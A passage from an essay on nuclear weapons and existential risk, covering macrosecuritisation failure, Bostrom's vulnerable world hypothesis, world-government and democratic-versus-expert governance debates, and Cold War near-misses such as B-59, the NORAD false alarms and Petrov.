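The political scientist Nathan Sears studied this failure as part of a wider pattern. He drew on securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a security matter when someone presents it as a threat to survival and the relevant audience accepts extraordinary measures against it. Macrosecuritisation is the same process applied to threats to humanity. It can fail because the audience does not believe the warning, or believes it but will not accept the measures.

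Sears's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Great power rivalry and macrosecuritization failure*, looked for the cause in relations between the strongest states. People who warn of a danger to humanity have to persuade governments whose main job is to protect their nations from one another. Rival powers also see a terrible weapon as an advantage they might gain or lose. In 1946 the scientists' warning that everyone was in danger competed with the warning that the Soviets had spies in the bomb project, and the second had a clearer remedy.

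The 1972 ban on biological weapons suggests that rivalry does not always prevent agreement. The superpowers accepted it three years after the United States had given up its own biological weapons. But Washington thought these weapons had little military value, and the treaty had no inspections. The Soviet Union went on to build a huge secret programme, the kind of cheating that American military chiefs had feared under an agreement on the atomic bomb.

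Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer as an explanation that policymakers who take a world of states for granted tend to treat existential threats as a permanent condition. Yet calling a threat existential implies that humanity's time could run out. Their explanation fits Cold War deterrence fairly well, since governments planned decades ahead for managing it but made hardly any plans for ending it.

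Sears's own remedy was "existential security", which makes humankind the thing to protect and its survival the main aim, relies on both states and global institutions, and plans across generations (Sears 2020, *Existential security*). *Nathan Sears*, a tribute in the journal *Global Policy*, says he wanted to redefine the great powers by asking "who can destroy the world?" Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit him with one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk, but in their subtitle they ask whether the result would be "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". Their worry has some basis in the theory itself, because declaring a threat to survival is a way to justify measures that people would otherwise refuse, and a government that claimed to be saving humanity could justify almost anything.

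### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) extended the argument beyond nuclear weapons. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition".

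Three things define that condition. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something illegal, even when more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose it. The world has no reliable way to solve problems of cooperation when vital security interests are at stake. And people and governments have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

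Bostrom defines "devastation" as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. This is a much lower bar than existential catastrophe, so a nuclear war could count as devastation even if humanity eventually recovered.

He sorts the ways a technology could make the world vulnerable by who does the damage and why:

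- **Type 1, "easy nukes":** Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it. Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
- **Type 2a, "safe first strike":** Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do so, for example because whoever attacks first survives.
- **Type 2b, "worse global warming":** Very many people have incentives to do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe.
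- **Type 0, "surprising strangelets":** A technology has a hidden risk that even well-coordinated people overlook. The name comes from a hypothetical physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter.

Real nuclear weapons were a grey ball. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, so nuclear weapons are not a Type 1 vulnerability. The Cold War came closer to Type 2a. Before the mid-1960s, American plans leaned more towards striking Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis. Missile submarines then reduced what either side could gain by striking first. Bostrom asks readers to imagine that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Fear alone might then have started a war. The superpowers also had some luck with Type 0. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called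 Castle Bravo to yield six megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would react. In 1945 a similar mistake about whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere might have killed everyone.

Bostrom's two main remedies are preventive policing and global governance. Full protection against Type 1 technologies would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. That would have been little use in October 1962, because the danger came from Kennedy and Khrushchev's decisions as heads of government, not from people hiding from the police. The relevant remedy in the Cold War was global governance, an effective way to settle conflicts between states and enforce the result. The two remedies overlap a little, because an authority would have to watch people inside every country, as well as their governments, to be sure nobody had kept a few warheads.

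The Cold War fits the hypothesis awkwardly, because the world has spent about eighty years with nuclear weapons in something like the default condition, and no devastation has followed. This does not refute the hypothesis, since Bostrom sets no deadline. He also does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

### A world state and the danger of tyranny

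Craig thinks only a world state can solve the nuclear problem for good. He calls it "Weberian", after the sociologist Max Weber, because it would have a monopoly on the weapons of war and its subjects would regard its power as legitimate. Without that monopoly, a nuclear-armed country could defy the world state's laws, and the world state would have to back down or fight.

Hans Morgenthau, a leading American theorist of power politics, had earlier rejected world government but came to support it by 1960. He also thought the superpowers could not create a world state until they had settled their rivalry. He found both alternatives unacceptable, whether the United States disarming alone or the West conquering the Soviet Union, so he could only recommend diplomacy and arms control until the Cold War ended.

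If a world state became a tyranny, its subjects could not flee to another country, and no foreign power could help them. A world state might therefore replace one existential risk with another. Ord estimates the existential risk from nuclear war at one in a thousand. Even if a world state removed that risk completely, it would leave humanity in greater existential danger if its own chance of becoming a permanent tyranny were higher than one in a thousand. This comparison leaves out the billions who might die in a war from which humanity recovered, and the other dangers that a world state might reduce. Even so, supporters of a world state have to show that it would be extremely unlikely to become a permanent tyranny. Craig takes the fear of tyranny seriously, but says only that people should think of ways to prevent it. The next section covers the separate dispute over whether such a state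 should be democratic.

Craig's own history is also the best evidence that governments would refuse to join. Bess (2022), in *Planet in Peril*, answers that large political changes that look impossible can happen gradually. In 1950 Western Europe had just emerged from a devastating war, and about four decades later its governments signed the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. Bess expects global cooperation to grow in the same way over the next century. But Western Europeans built their union under American military protection and with a common adversary in Moscow, and the world as a whole has neither. Gradual change may also be too slow, since even at the illustrative risk of one per cent a year, nuclear war within a century is more likely than not. Bess accepts that the attempt may fail, and recommends practical measures to gain time.

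### One world without a world state

In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney describes a broader school that he calls nuclear one-worldism. Its members believe that nuclear weapons have changed the world so much that people can survive only by changing the political order too. In the early years, almost all of them wanted a world state, but they proposed very different kinds. The American writer James Burnham proposed that the United States use its nuclear monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union and then rule the world. A committee in Chicago drafted a constitution for a liberal federation. More cautious federalists wanted a state that would exist only to hold a monopoly on nuclear weapons. They proposed many checks and balances, but Deudney says none seemed strong enough to rely on.

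Deudney therefore wants to avoid creating the dangerous power. Under his plan, states would dismantle all their deployed nuclear weapons rather than hand them to a world body. Each state would keep some nuclear material and the means to rebuild a bomb, stored at heavily protected sites that the others could monitor. A state that cheated would know that its victims could rearm. States would change their constitutions in parallel so that more than one authority had to agree to any nuclear use. Leaders would swear oaths to the agreement and face criminal prosecution if they broke the rules. Deudney even suggests occasionally setting off a bomb in a remote place, with responsible officials as close as is minimally safe, to remind them what it does.

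The plan has an advantage over Craig's because it removes weapons from rivals without giving them to a common authority. It would also restore the time for discussion that the speed of missiles took away. Craig objects that somebody would still have to catch and stop cheaters. He thinks only the United States could lead such a system, so Russia and China would see it much as Stalin saw Baruch's plan. Deudney's mutual monitoring partly answers this objection, because no single country has to be the inspector. It would help less in a crisis in which everyone begins to rearm. The economist Thomas Schelling warned in 2009 that countries in a world without nuclear weapons would have plans to rebuild them quickly, and that whoever finished first might be tempted to strike. Deudney's plan would lengthen the time between deciding to use the weapons and being able to use them, but a race to rearm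 could still start.

States have done little of this, even though nuclear war threatens their own survival as well as humanity's. Lewis-Jones attributes this to "ontological security", a government's need for a stable sense of what kind of state it is. Familiar routines can meet that need even when they are physically dangerous. In his view, the United States came to understand itself partly through its opposition to the Soviet Union, and deterrence became one of the routines that confirmed its identity. He proposes that the great powers replace the American-led order with "common security", an idea dating to a 1982 international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme. Rivals would seek safety with each other rather than against each other and recognise one another's equal right to survive.

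He concludes too quickly that, because deterrence is dangerous, survival cannot be the reason for it. A patient may choose a dangerous operation to live. If a government believes that disarming alone is riskier than keeping its weapons, deterrence can be a rational gamble on survival, and ordinary distrust explains it without any appeal to identity. Identity might explain something narrower, such as why Britain has kept its own bomb despite American protection. Lewis-Jones admits that existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their national interest, so it faces the same difficulty that arose in 1946.

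### What treaties achieved

Many people who accept the argument about shared danger still think the superpowers dealt with it well enough by treaty. The weakest form of cooperation was the hotline, a teleprinter link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and used during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. It helped leaders avoid misunderstandings but did not limit what they could do.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved more. In 1963 Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Bostrom gives treaties part of the credit, though American promises to protect allies such as West Germany probably mattered too. Members without nuclear weapons also accept international inspection of their nuclear materials, which is part of what the planners of 1946 had wanted. But the treaty mainly bound states that had no nuclear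 weapons, since the five recognised nuclear powers did not have to accept the same controls and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best evidence for the defenders. It required the superpowers to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles and allowed American inspectors to watch on Soviet soil. Stalin would have found that unthinkable, so Soviet resistance to inspection was not permanent. Deudney credits one-worldist ideas with some of the change. Gorbachev had come to think that human survival mattered more than class struggle, and Reagan had been active in the Los Angeles peace movement in the 1940s. The world has cut its stock of warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 without a world government.

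These agreements reduced the danger but left the basic decision with each state. Most of the superpower treaties limited missiles and aircraft rather than warheads, and the INF Treaty let each side keep the warheads from the missiles it destroyed. The remaining arsenals are large enough for a catastrophic war. Governments can also leave the agreements. The INF Treaty allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Deudney blames the states that abandoned such agreements rather than arms control itself, but the nuclear union he proposes would also let its members withdraw.

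## Whether stronger decision-making should be more democratic or less

Craig's world state and Deudney's system of mutual monitoring would both constrain governments, but neither plan settles whether the people running it should answer to voters, a jury drawn by lot, or unelected experts. A single country that wants to handle its own weapons more safely faces the same choice. Writers who agree that existential risk calls for stronger decision-making disagree sharply about which of these to choose.

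### An argument against requiring democracy

*Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, a 2024 article by Porter and Gibbons, starts from Rawls's best-known thought experiment, in which people, called "parties", choose the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know their own class, talents, religion or generation, so they cannot rig the principles in their favour. Rawls argued that they would guarantee everyone the same basic liberties, including one vote each and an equal right to hold office.

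Because the parties do not know which generation they belong to, they must choose principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Nobody would want their ancestors to have followed a principle that made extinction more likely. So before guaranteeing everyone a vote, the parties would ask whether democracies are good at reducing existential risk. They cannot find out directly, since nobody can wait for an extinction and then compare how governments handled it. Porter and Gibbons instead examine how well democracies make informed, rational and long-term decisions in general, and find three weaknesses.

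Voters are ignorant, because learning about policy takes a lot of time and a single vote almost never changes the result. They are also irrational, because holding a false political belief does them very little harm, while giving it up may lose them friends who share it. Elections reward short-termism, because politicians gain from benefits that voters can see before the next election, and people who are not yet born cannot punish them for the harms. Bertram (2022), in *Is there a democratic path to civilizational survival?*, voiced a similar worry about Britain, where he thought nobody could get elected without promising not to do what was necessary.

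Nuclear weapons fit this diagnosis only in part. Porter and Gibbons describe most existential risks as remote, improbable and complicated, but during the Cold War a nuclear war could have started at any time. Short-termism still mattered, because most of the danger lay beyond any one leader's time in office. If the risk of nuclear war were one per cent a year, the chance of one would be about 4 per cent during a president's four-year term, compared with 63 per cent over a century. But most of the danger also lay beyond a dictator's time in power. Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union for 18 years without facing a contested election, and the same assumption gives a chance of about 17 per cent over that period.

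Porter and Gibbons conclude that the parties have a reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice. They recommend "political experimentalism", which would let societies try some non-democratic systems and see which work best. A society might give better-informed citizens more power, or fill its legislature by lot. It would have to keep all of Rawls's other protections, such as freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity, which rules out dictatorship. They compare the parties to a gambler who must bet before inspecting the horses, and democracy to a horse he sees hobble past with three legs in casts. The other horses may be in even worse shape, but he has no reason to assume that this one will win every race.

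They do not claim that democracy does worse than the alternatives, or that they know which system would do best. They write of democracy's ability to minimise existential risk, "We claim only that it is doubtful whether it always would." Nor do they claim that the parties should drop the requirement all things considered. Other arguments for equal votes might outweigh this one, especially Rawls's argument that political equality supports citizens' self-respect, which they do not assess.

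The conclusion that democracy may not always minimise existential risk is modest and hard to dispute, but it proves too much. The same doubt applies to free speech, which protected a magazine that wanted to explain how the hydrogen bomb works. Porter and Gibbons accept that similar arguments might count against other liberties. Most people would want to know how much danger a right adds before giving it up, and the paper's conclusion does not establish that.

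### An argument for involving more people

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, think the danger comes mainly from small groups with too much power. They criticise the dominant school of existential risk research, which they call "techno-utopian", for resting on values that few people share, and cite Bostrom's remedy of worldwide surveillance as an example of what it can recommend. They argue that the people who would run the surveillance are often the ones who create the dangers, including military establishments and powerful states.

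They define democracy as more than elections, and want a diverse group of people with equal power to deliberate and then vote. They give three reasons. First, choosing which risks humanity should take depends on values, so everyone should have a say. Second, diverse groups make better judgements. Third, voters limit the harm leaders can do, because people rarely agree to a policy that might kill them.

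Cremer and Kemp also argue that fear makes governments less democratic without making anyone safer. They call this the "Stomp Reflex", and one of their main examples is the concentration of launch authority in the American president. They note that Nixon once boasted he could pick up a telephone and have 70 million people dead within 25 minutes. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where the executive had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. That finding is suggestive, but governments that give themselves sweeping powers may be bad at disaster relief for other reasons.

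Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, developed the historical side of the argument in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He uses "Goliath" to mean a large society that a few people dominate by force. In an interview for Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025), he said that the first Goliaths arose where rulers could seize stored grain and monopolise weapons, and where people had nowhere to flee. By his account, wealth then became more unequal, elites fought over a few top positions, and the weakened society fell to a drought or an invasion it might once have survived. He added that small groups of similar people tend to make bad decisions, especially if they benefit from the way things are.

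Kemp finds growing inequality before every major collapse he discusses, including Rome's and Han China's. This is strong evidence only if inequality was less common in societies that lasted. Recovering from a drought also differs from preventing a nuclear war. An equal society might share its food fairly after an attack that it had done nothing to prevent.

One of Kemp's own findings weakens the case for his remedy. He told Mongabay that people become more authoritarian when they feel threatened, and that societies living next to a Goliath often turned into one. If so, an electorate facing the Soviet Union might have voted to give the president more power. Kemp's remedy would still make sense if ordinary people took part before a crisis began, but there is less reason to expect them to resist the Stomp Reflex during one.

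### Whether large groups judge better

The two sides disagree most directly about the wisdom of crowds. The best-known mathematical argument for it is a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each independently has a probability *p* of choosing it. If *p* is above one half, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 1,001 voters, the majority is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time if *p* = 0.55, but less than 0.1 per cent of the time if *p* = 0.45.

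Porter and Gibbons doubt that a voter has even a one-half chance of being right on questions like existential risk, and note that the right answer is often not on the ballot. Voters' judgments are also not independent. In 1960 millions of Americans heard the same false claim about a missile gap, and adding more voters could not cancel out an error they shared.

Cremer and Kemp rely more on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed in a mathematical model that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a group of the best individual ones. The best problem-solvers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place, whereas a diverse group usually includes somebody who can see a way forward. Porter and Gibbons reply that this works only if the members are competent enough. Another limit is that the model assumes everyone can recognise a better answer once somebody finds it. With nuclear deterrence,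 people could study the same policy for forty years and still disagree about whether it was making war less likely.

Voters might also decide well by following parties, newspapers or experts they trust. Porter and Gibbons answer that parties often pander to mistaken beliefs, and that choosing a reliable guide takes some of the same effort that voters avoid. This is true of many voters, but it supports rule by experts less than Porter and Gibbons suggest. The American planners who put several warheads on each missile were well informed and mostly resembled one another, and their decision made arms control harder.

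Defenders of democracy can also point to its record. Cremer and Kemp cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, and that wars become rarer still when women can vote. Porter and Gibbons accept that existing democracies outperform existing autocracies, but they think liberal institutions such as markets and civil rights may explain this better than elections do. They also point out that almost nobody has tried the alternatives they propose, so the record provides little evidence about them. That is fair, but it also means that nobody has had a chance to discover the faults of the systems they are comparing with democracy.

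### What citizens' assemblies add

Perhaps democracies could overcome short-termism without abandoning equal votes. Porter and Gibbons consider six reforms. A constitution could protect future generations, and an ombudsman could enforce it. Parliaments could reserve seats for young people or give their votes more weight. A chamber drawn by lot could review legislation, as could a chamber required to represent young people and those not yet born.

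They expect the first two reforms to produce long-term policies as ill-informed as the short-term ones. They add that extra votes and reserved seats for the young would violate political equality. They rate chambers drawn by lot highest, because the members would have time to study and would not need to win re-election. They still object that such chambers would mostly give advice, and that a chamber that screened out the most ignorant candidates might do better.

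Kemp wants to use the same device to make decisions more democratic. At a talk reported in Stanford's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* (2026), he proposed giving citizen juries briefed by experts a say in existential decisions, and noted that ancient Athens used lotteries to keep power from a small elite. He told Mongabay that members of an assembly serve too briefly for power to corrupt them. Resilience's *Goliath’s Curse* (2026), a review of his book, criticizes him for failing to identify a way forward. He does propose one, but the people whose power he wants to reduce would have to agree to it.

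Evidence from real assemblies is encouraging on one narrow point, that ordinary people can understand a technical subject and support measures that would require sacrifices from them. According to Cremer and Kemp, citizens who study a subject together often become more concerned about it and more willing to act. In France, 150 people chosen by lot spent several months on climate policy in 2019 and 2020, and recommended changes across the economy and a law against "ecocide", the large-scale destruction of nature.

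However, they could not impose those measures, and the French government weakened many of them. They also worked in public on a danger that builds up over decades. A jury on nuclear strategy would depend on officials for secret information and would have to consider how an opponent might exploit its decision. Like Dahl's minipopulus, it could debate policy but not a launch. Athens shows why time to debate is valuable. In 427 BC its assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a rebellious city, and changed its mind the next day. A second ship arrived just in time to stop the massacre, whereas a missile cannot be recalled after launch.

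It is also unclear whether citizens who dislike risk would choose the safer policy. Cremer and Kemp mention complaints that the public is far too cautious about nuclear power, and refusing to build a reactor can mean burning more coal. During the Cold War, cautious people could reasonably disagree about whether it was more dangerous to have too many missiles or too few. Voters can restrain a leader they recognise as reckless, but they give less protection when each side of the debate thinks the other is reckless.

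A national assembly would still leave foreigners without a voice. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes an assembly representing all of humanity to decide how fast companies develop the most powerful artificial intelligence. The essay compares rival governments to hunters who would all prefer to catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. On this view, governments need reassurance more than coercion by a world government. Cold War governments would have benefited from such reassurance, but it would have had to come from inspectors with access to military sites. An assembly might have made the inspectors' findings more credible, but it could not have replaced the inspectors.

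### Experiments that nobody can stop

Some people would give up much more than equal votes. Huemer (2020) argues that freedom combined with advanced technology creates existential risk, and observes that freer societies have more crime. His argument suits weapons that a lone criminal could build, but it fits the Cold War poorly. He himself warns about the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, which is a danger from too little control over a ruler.

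The economist Bryan Caplan supplied arguments for both sides. Porter and Gibbons use his work on irrational voters but also cite his 2008 essay "The Totalitarian Threat", which warns that a permanent world tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. Caplan thought that totalitarian states had softened when new leaders lost faith in the system, and when their people could see that life was better abroad. Under a world government, people would have no other country to compare with their own. He guessed a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one.

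These numbers are guesses, but the gap between them matters most. It counts against any world state, especially an undemocratic one. Porter and Gibbons would guard against tyranny by allowing only systems that respect citizens' other liberties.

But somebody has to enforce that condition, and elections are one of the few ways to remove rulers who break it. Liberal societies without democracy have been rare. Hong Kong was perhaps the closest example during the Cold War. Its people had independent courts and a fairly free press but could not choose their governor. The governor answered to ministers in London, whom British voters could remove. After Britain left in 1997, those liberties lasted only as long as Beijing tolerated them.

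Political experiments also need results that people can interpret. Suppose a new system halved the yearly risk of nuclear war from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance of getting through fifty years without one would rise from 61 per cent to 78 per cent, but a country that survived could not tell whether it would have done so under the old system. Porter and Gibbons would judge the experiments by how well they handled other complex, long-term problems. That might work for pensions or flood defences, but it would be a weak guide to how a government behaves in a nuclear crisis. If an experiment took away citizens' right to vote, they also could not vote to end it.

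### Biological weapons in two political systems

Biological weapons look like a test of democracy because the superpowers treated them so differently. The United States renounced them in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after the 1972 ban, and the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

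This seems to support Cremer and Kemp, since a small group that answered to nobody made the world more dangerous, but Nixon's decision to end the American programme also came from a small group. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review, officials and scientific advisers carried it out in private, and the president announced the result. Voters had no more say in ending the programme than in starting it during the Second World War, and it had run under elected presidents for more than 25 years.

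Democratic pressure did help bring about the review. In 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah near a site where the army was testing nerve gas. Congressman Richard McCarthy began asking questions about chemical and biological weapons, journalists investigated them, and in August 1969 the Senate voted unanimously to restrict both programmes. Laird had asked for the review partly because he expected more criticism from Congress, a pressure that Soviet defence ministers did not face.

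Military calculation probably mattered more to the outcome. Nixon's advisers thought that germs were unreliable weapons and that developing them showed poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon reasoned that he could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. He kept thousands of nuclear warheads, under the same constitution and with the same voters, because he thought they were useful. Democracy may have made it easier to give up a weapon the government did not much want, but there is little sign that it could have made Nixon give up a weapon he considered useful.

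The two systems differed more clearly in what happened afterwards. The Central Intelligence Agency kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against Nixon's orders. In 1975 a Senate committee exposed this in public hearings and questioned the officials responsible. Journalists in a liberal state without elections might have uncovered the same story, but the committee could compel testimony, and its members owed their seats to voters rather than to the president. In Sverdlovsk the KGB confiscated the victims' hospital records, and no legislator could ask for them.

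## Whether the Cold War was survived by good management or by luck

What the Cold War teaches about democracy and existential risk depends on why there was no nuclear war. If governments managed the weapons so well that war was always very unlikely, a democracy could hope to live with them for centuries. If war was fairly likely and the superpowers got lucky, the period shows only that a dangerous arrangement can last 42 years. The answer still matters to governments. Lewis-Jones, in *Nuclear deterrence or nuclear collapse*, thinks NATO's members accept the risk of nuclear use partly because deterrence held through Cold War crises, and may assume it would hold in the next one.

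### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet submarines left their Arctic base for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. American ships and aircraft hunted them, and on the night of 27 October one of them, B-59, had to surface to charge its batteries. The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected the evidence about what happened next. Planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the submarine's conning tower, shone searchlights on it and fired more than 300 cannon shells. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He called for an emergency dive and told his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo.

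A signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

In 2002 the Archive's director, Thomas Blanton, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, but the evidence is weaker than his claim suggests. Savitsky died before historians could ask him about it. In his only known public account, from 1997, Arkhipov left out his own role and avoided saying that Savitsky nearly used a nuclear weapon. He resented the story as a slur on the Soviet armed forces, so he had a motive to play it down. Four other submariners confirmed that Savitsky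 gave the order, but none of them saw the exchange on the tower, and one of them commanded a different submarine.

It is also uncertain whether one nuclear torpedo would have started a general war. Still, the B-59 incident makes it harder to credit survival to Kennedy and Khrushchev. The Americans did not know at the time how close Savitsky had come, so Kennedy could have made every decision well and still depended on who was standing on the submarine's tower.

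### False alarms in 1979 and 1980

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed hundreds of Soviet missiles approaching. The computers had processed a drill as a real attack, according to UPI (2019). Earlier false warnings had looked wrong to the operators, but this one matched the all-out strike they expected, aimed at command centres, bombers and land-based missiles (Wright 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). Bomber and missile forces went on full alert and an emergency command plane took off (Kimball 2019). Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected a launch.

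The alarm of March 1980 began when the Soviet Union launched real missiles from near the Kuril Islands. Such launches were not unusual, but one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers held a conference to assess the threat and then ended it. William Odom described the alarm the next day in a memo to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, whom he served as military assistant (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*).

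NORAD's computers reported another attack on 3 June and again on 6 June. Engineers blamed a faulty computer chip. The staff had learned from the first alarm, and the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that they handled the second without calling a full threat conference, although some bomber crews still started their engines.

The most famous detail is also the least certain. In his memoirs, former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski with a call at three in the morning to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were in flight. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2012) places this call in November 1979, but Kimball places it in June 1980, with 2,200 missiles. Odom's notes, published in 2020, raise doubts about whether the call happened as Brzezinski remembered. Nobody disputes that the alarms happened, but it is unclear how close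 any of them came to reaching Carter, who would have had to decide whether to launch.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), President Carter's defense secretary advised him to expect another false alert but to trust that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis.

### Petrov and Able Archer

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* repeats the popular version of the story, in which he may have prevented an all-out nuclear war.

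The arms control analyst Pavel Podvig disagrees in a post for Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022). He has no doubt that Petrov told the truth and acted well, but he argues that the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever survived, partly because its geography gave it too little warning to launch sooner. An alarm could at most have led the leadership to issue a preliminary command, which readied the forces without firing anything. No missiles would have launched until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. At least three layers of command stood above Petrov's centre, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the mistake.

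That is too certain, since he also says that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Leaders can depart from their plans, especially when frightened. But if Podvig is right about the plans, the same false alarm would have been more dangerous in the United States, the more democratic superpower, because it was prepared to launch on warning.

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that he had acted on instinct rather than good information, and that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger".

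Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviets were. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used Eastern bloc records to argue that their commanders knew Able Archer 83 was an exercise and did not expect an attack. Nate Jones, who spent years getting the American documents declassified, thinks the danger was real. Gavin, in *How Dangerous* (2020), is closer to Miles, suggesting that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis. If Gavin is right, Perroots's decision was sensible but had little effect on whether war broke out.

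### Sagan and the safeguards

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American records to test two theories about how safely organisations can handle dangerous technology. "High reliability" theorists think such organisations can be extremely safe if their leaders put safety first, add backups, train people well and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" predicts that serious accidents will eventually happen in any system whose parts interact in ways too complicated for anyone to foresee and too fast for anyone to step in when they go wrong. Sagan found that the records fitted Perrow's theory better, even though no American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion.

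Some of the backups created new dangers. In the 1960s the air force kept a bomber flying near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent the crew could see whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 one of these planes caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If the plane had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, headquarters would have lost contact with Thule and detected a nuclear explosion there, which would have looked exactly like an attack.

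The organisations also repeated mistakes. On 28 October 1962 radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida, because a test tape simulating such an attack was running on their equipment. Seventeen years later, NORAD made much the same mistake on a larger scale. Podvig says the Soviet Union apparently had a similar accident with a training tape in the 1970s. Sagan thinks military organisations learn slowly because people who report errors risk blame and secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing the errors.

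American democracy helped somewhat here. Although voters could not take part in a launch decision, their representatives could help make a false alarm less likely to cause one. Congress investigated the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and published a report, and NORAD moved its testing to a separate site. By contrast, Petrov's alarm stayed secret until the Soviet Union was gone, and its main known consequence was what Podvig calls a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the system's designer.

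In *On the brink*, Tertrais (2017) argues the opposite. He reviewed dozens of alleged crises and technical incidents since 1945 and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons were prudent, and that even the worst incidents were "not-so-close". Chatham House, a London research institute, looked at similar evidence and found that individuals had averted disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol.

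Tertrais and Chatham House partly disagree about what counts as part of the system. Tertrais can treat a sceptical officer as a safeguard that worked, while Chatham House counts the same officer as luck, because someone else might have been on duty. The evidence for the safeguards is strongest in 1979 and 1980, when staff followed procedure and checked the computers against the sensors, and weakest on B-59, where the blocked stairway was an accident.

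Several layers of checks also give less protection in a crisis than they seem to. Suppose three people have to believe a false alarm before anyone acts on it. If each independently has a one in twenty chance of believing it, all three will believe one alarm in 8,000. In a crisis, when everyone is half expecting an attack, each might have a one in three chance, and all three would then believe one alarm in 27. The checks worked during the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but nobody in Washington thought war was imminent at those times, so these cases don't show how the checks would have worked in October 1962.

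### What surviving 42 years can prove

Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, argues that both skill and luck helped the world survive the Cold War. We credit a plane's safe landing to the pilot and the engineers, but planes sometimes crash, so every safe landing also owes a little to luck. On this view, good management lowered the yearly chance of nuclear war without removing it, and the important question is how low that chance was.

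Surviving the Cold War is weak evidence about whether good management or luck prevented a nuclear war. If the risk is the same every year, the chances of avoiding one are as follows.

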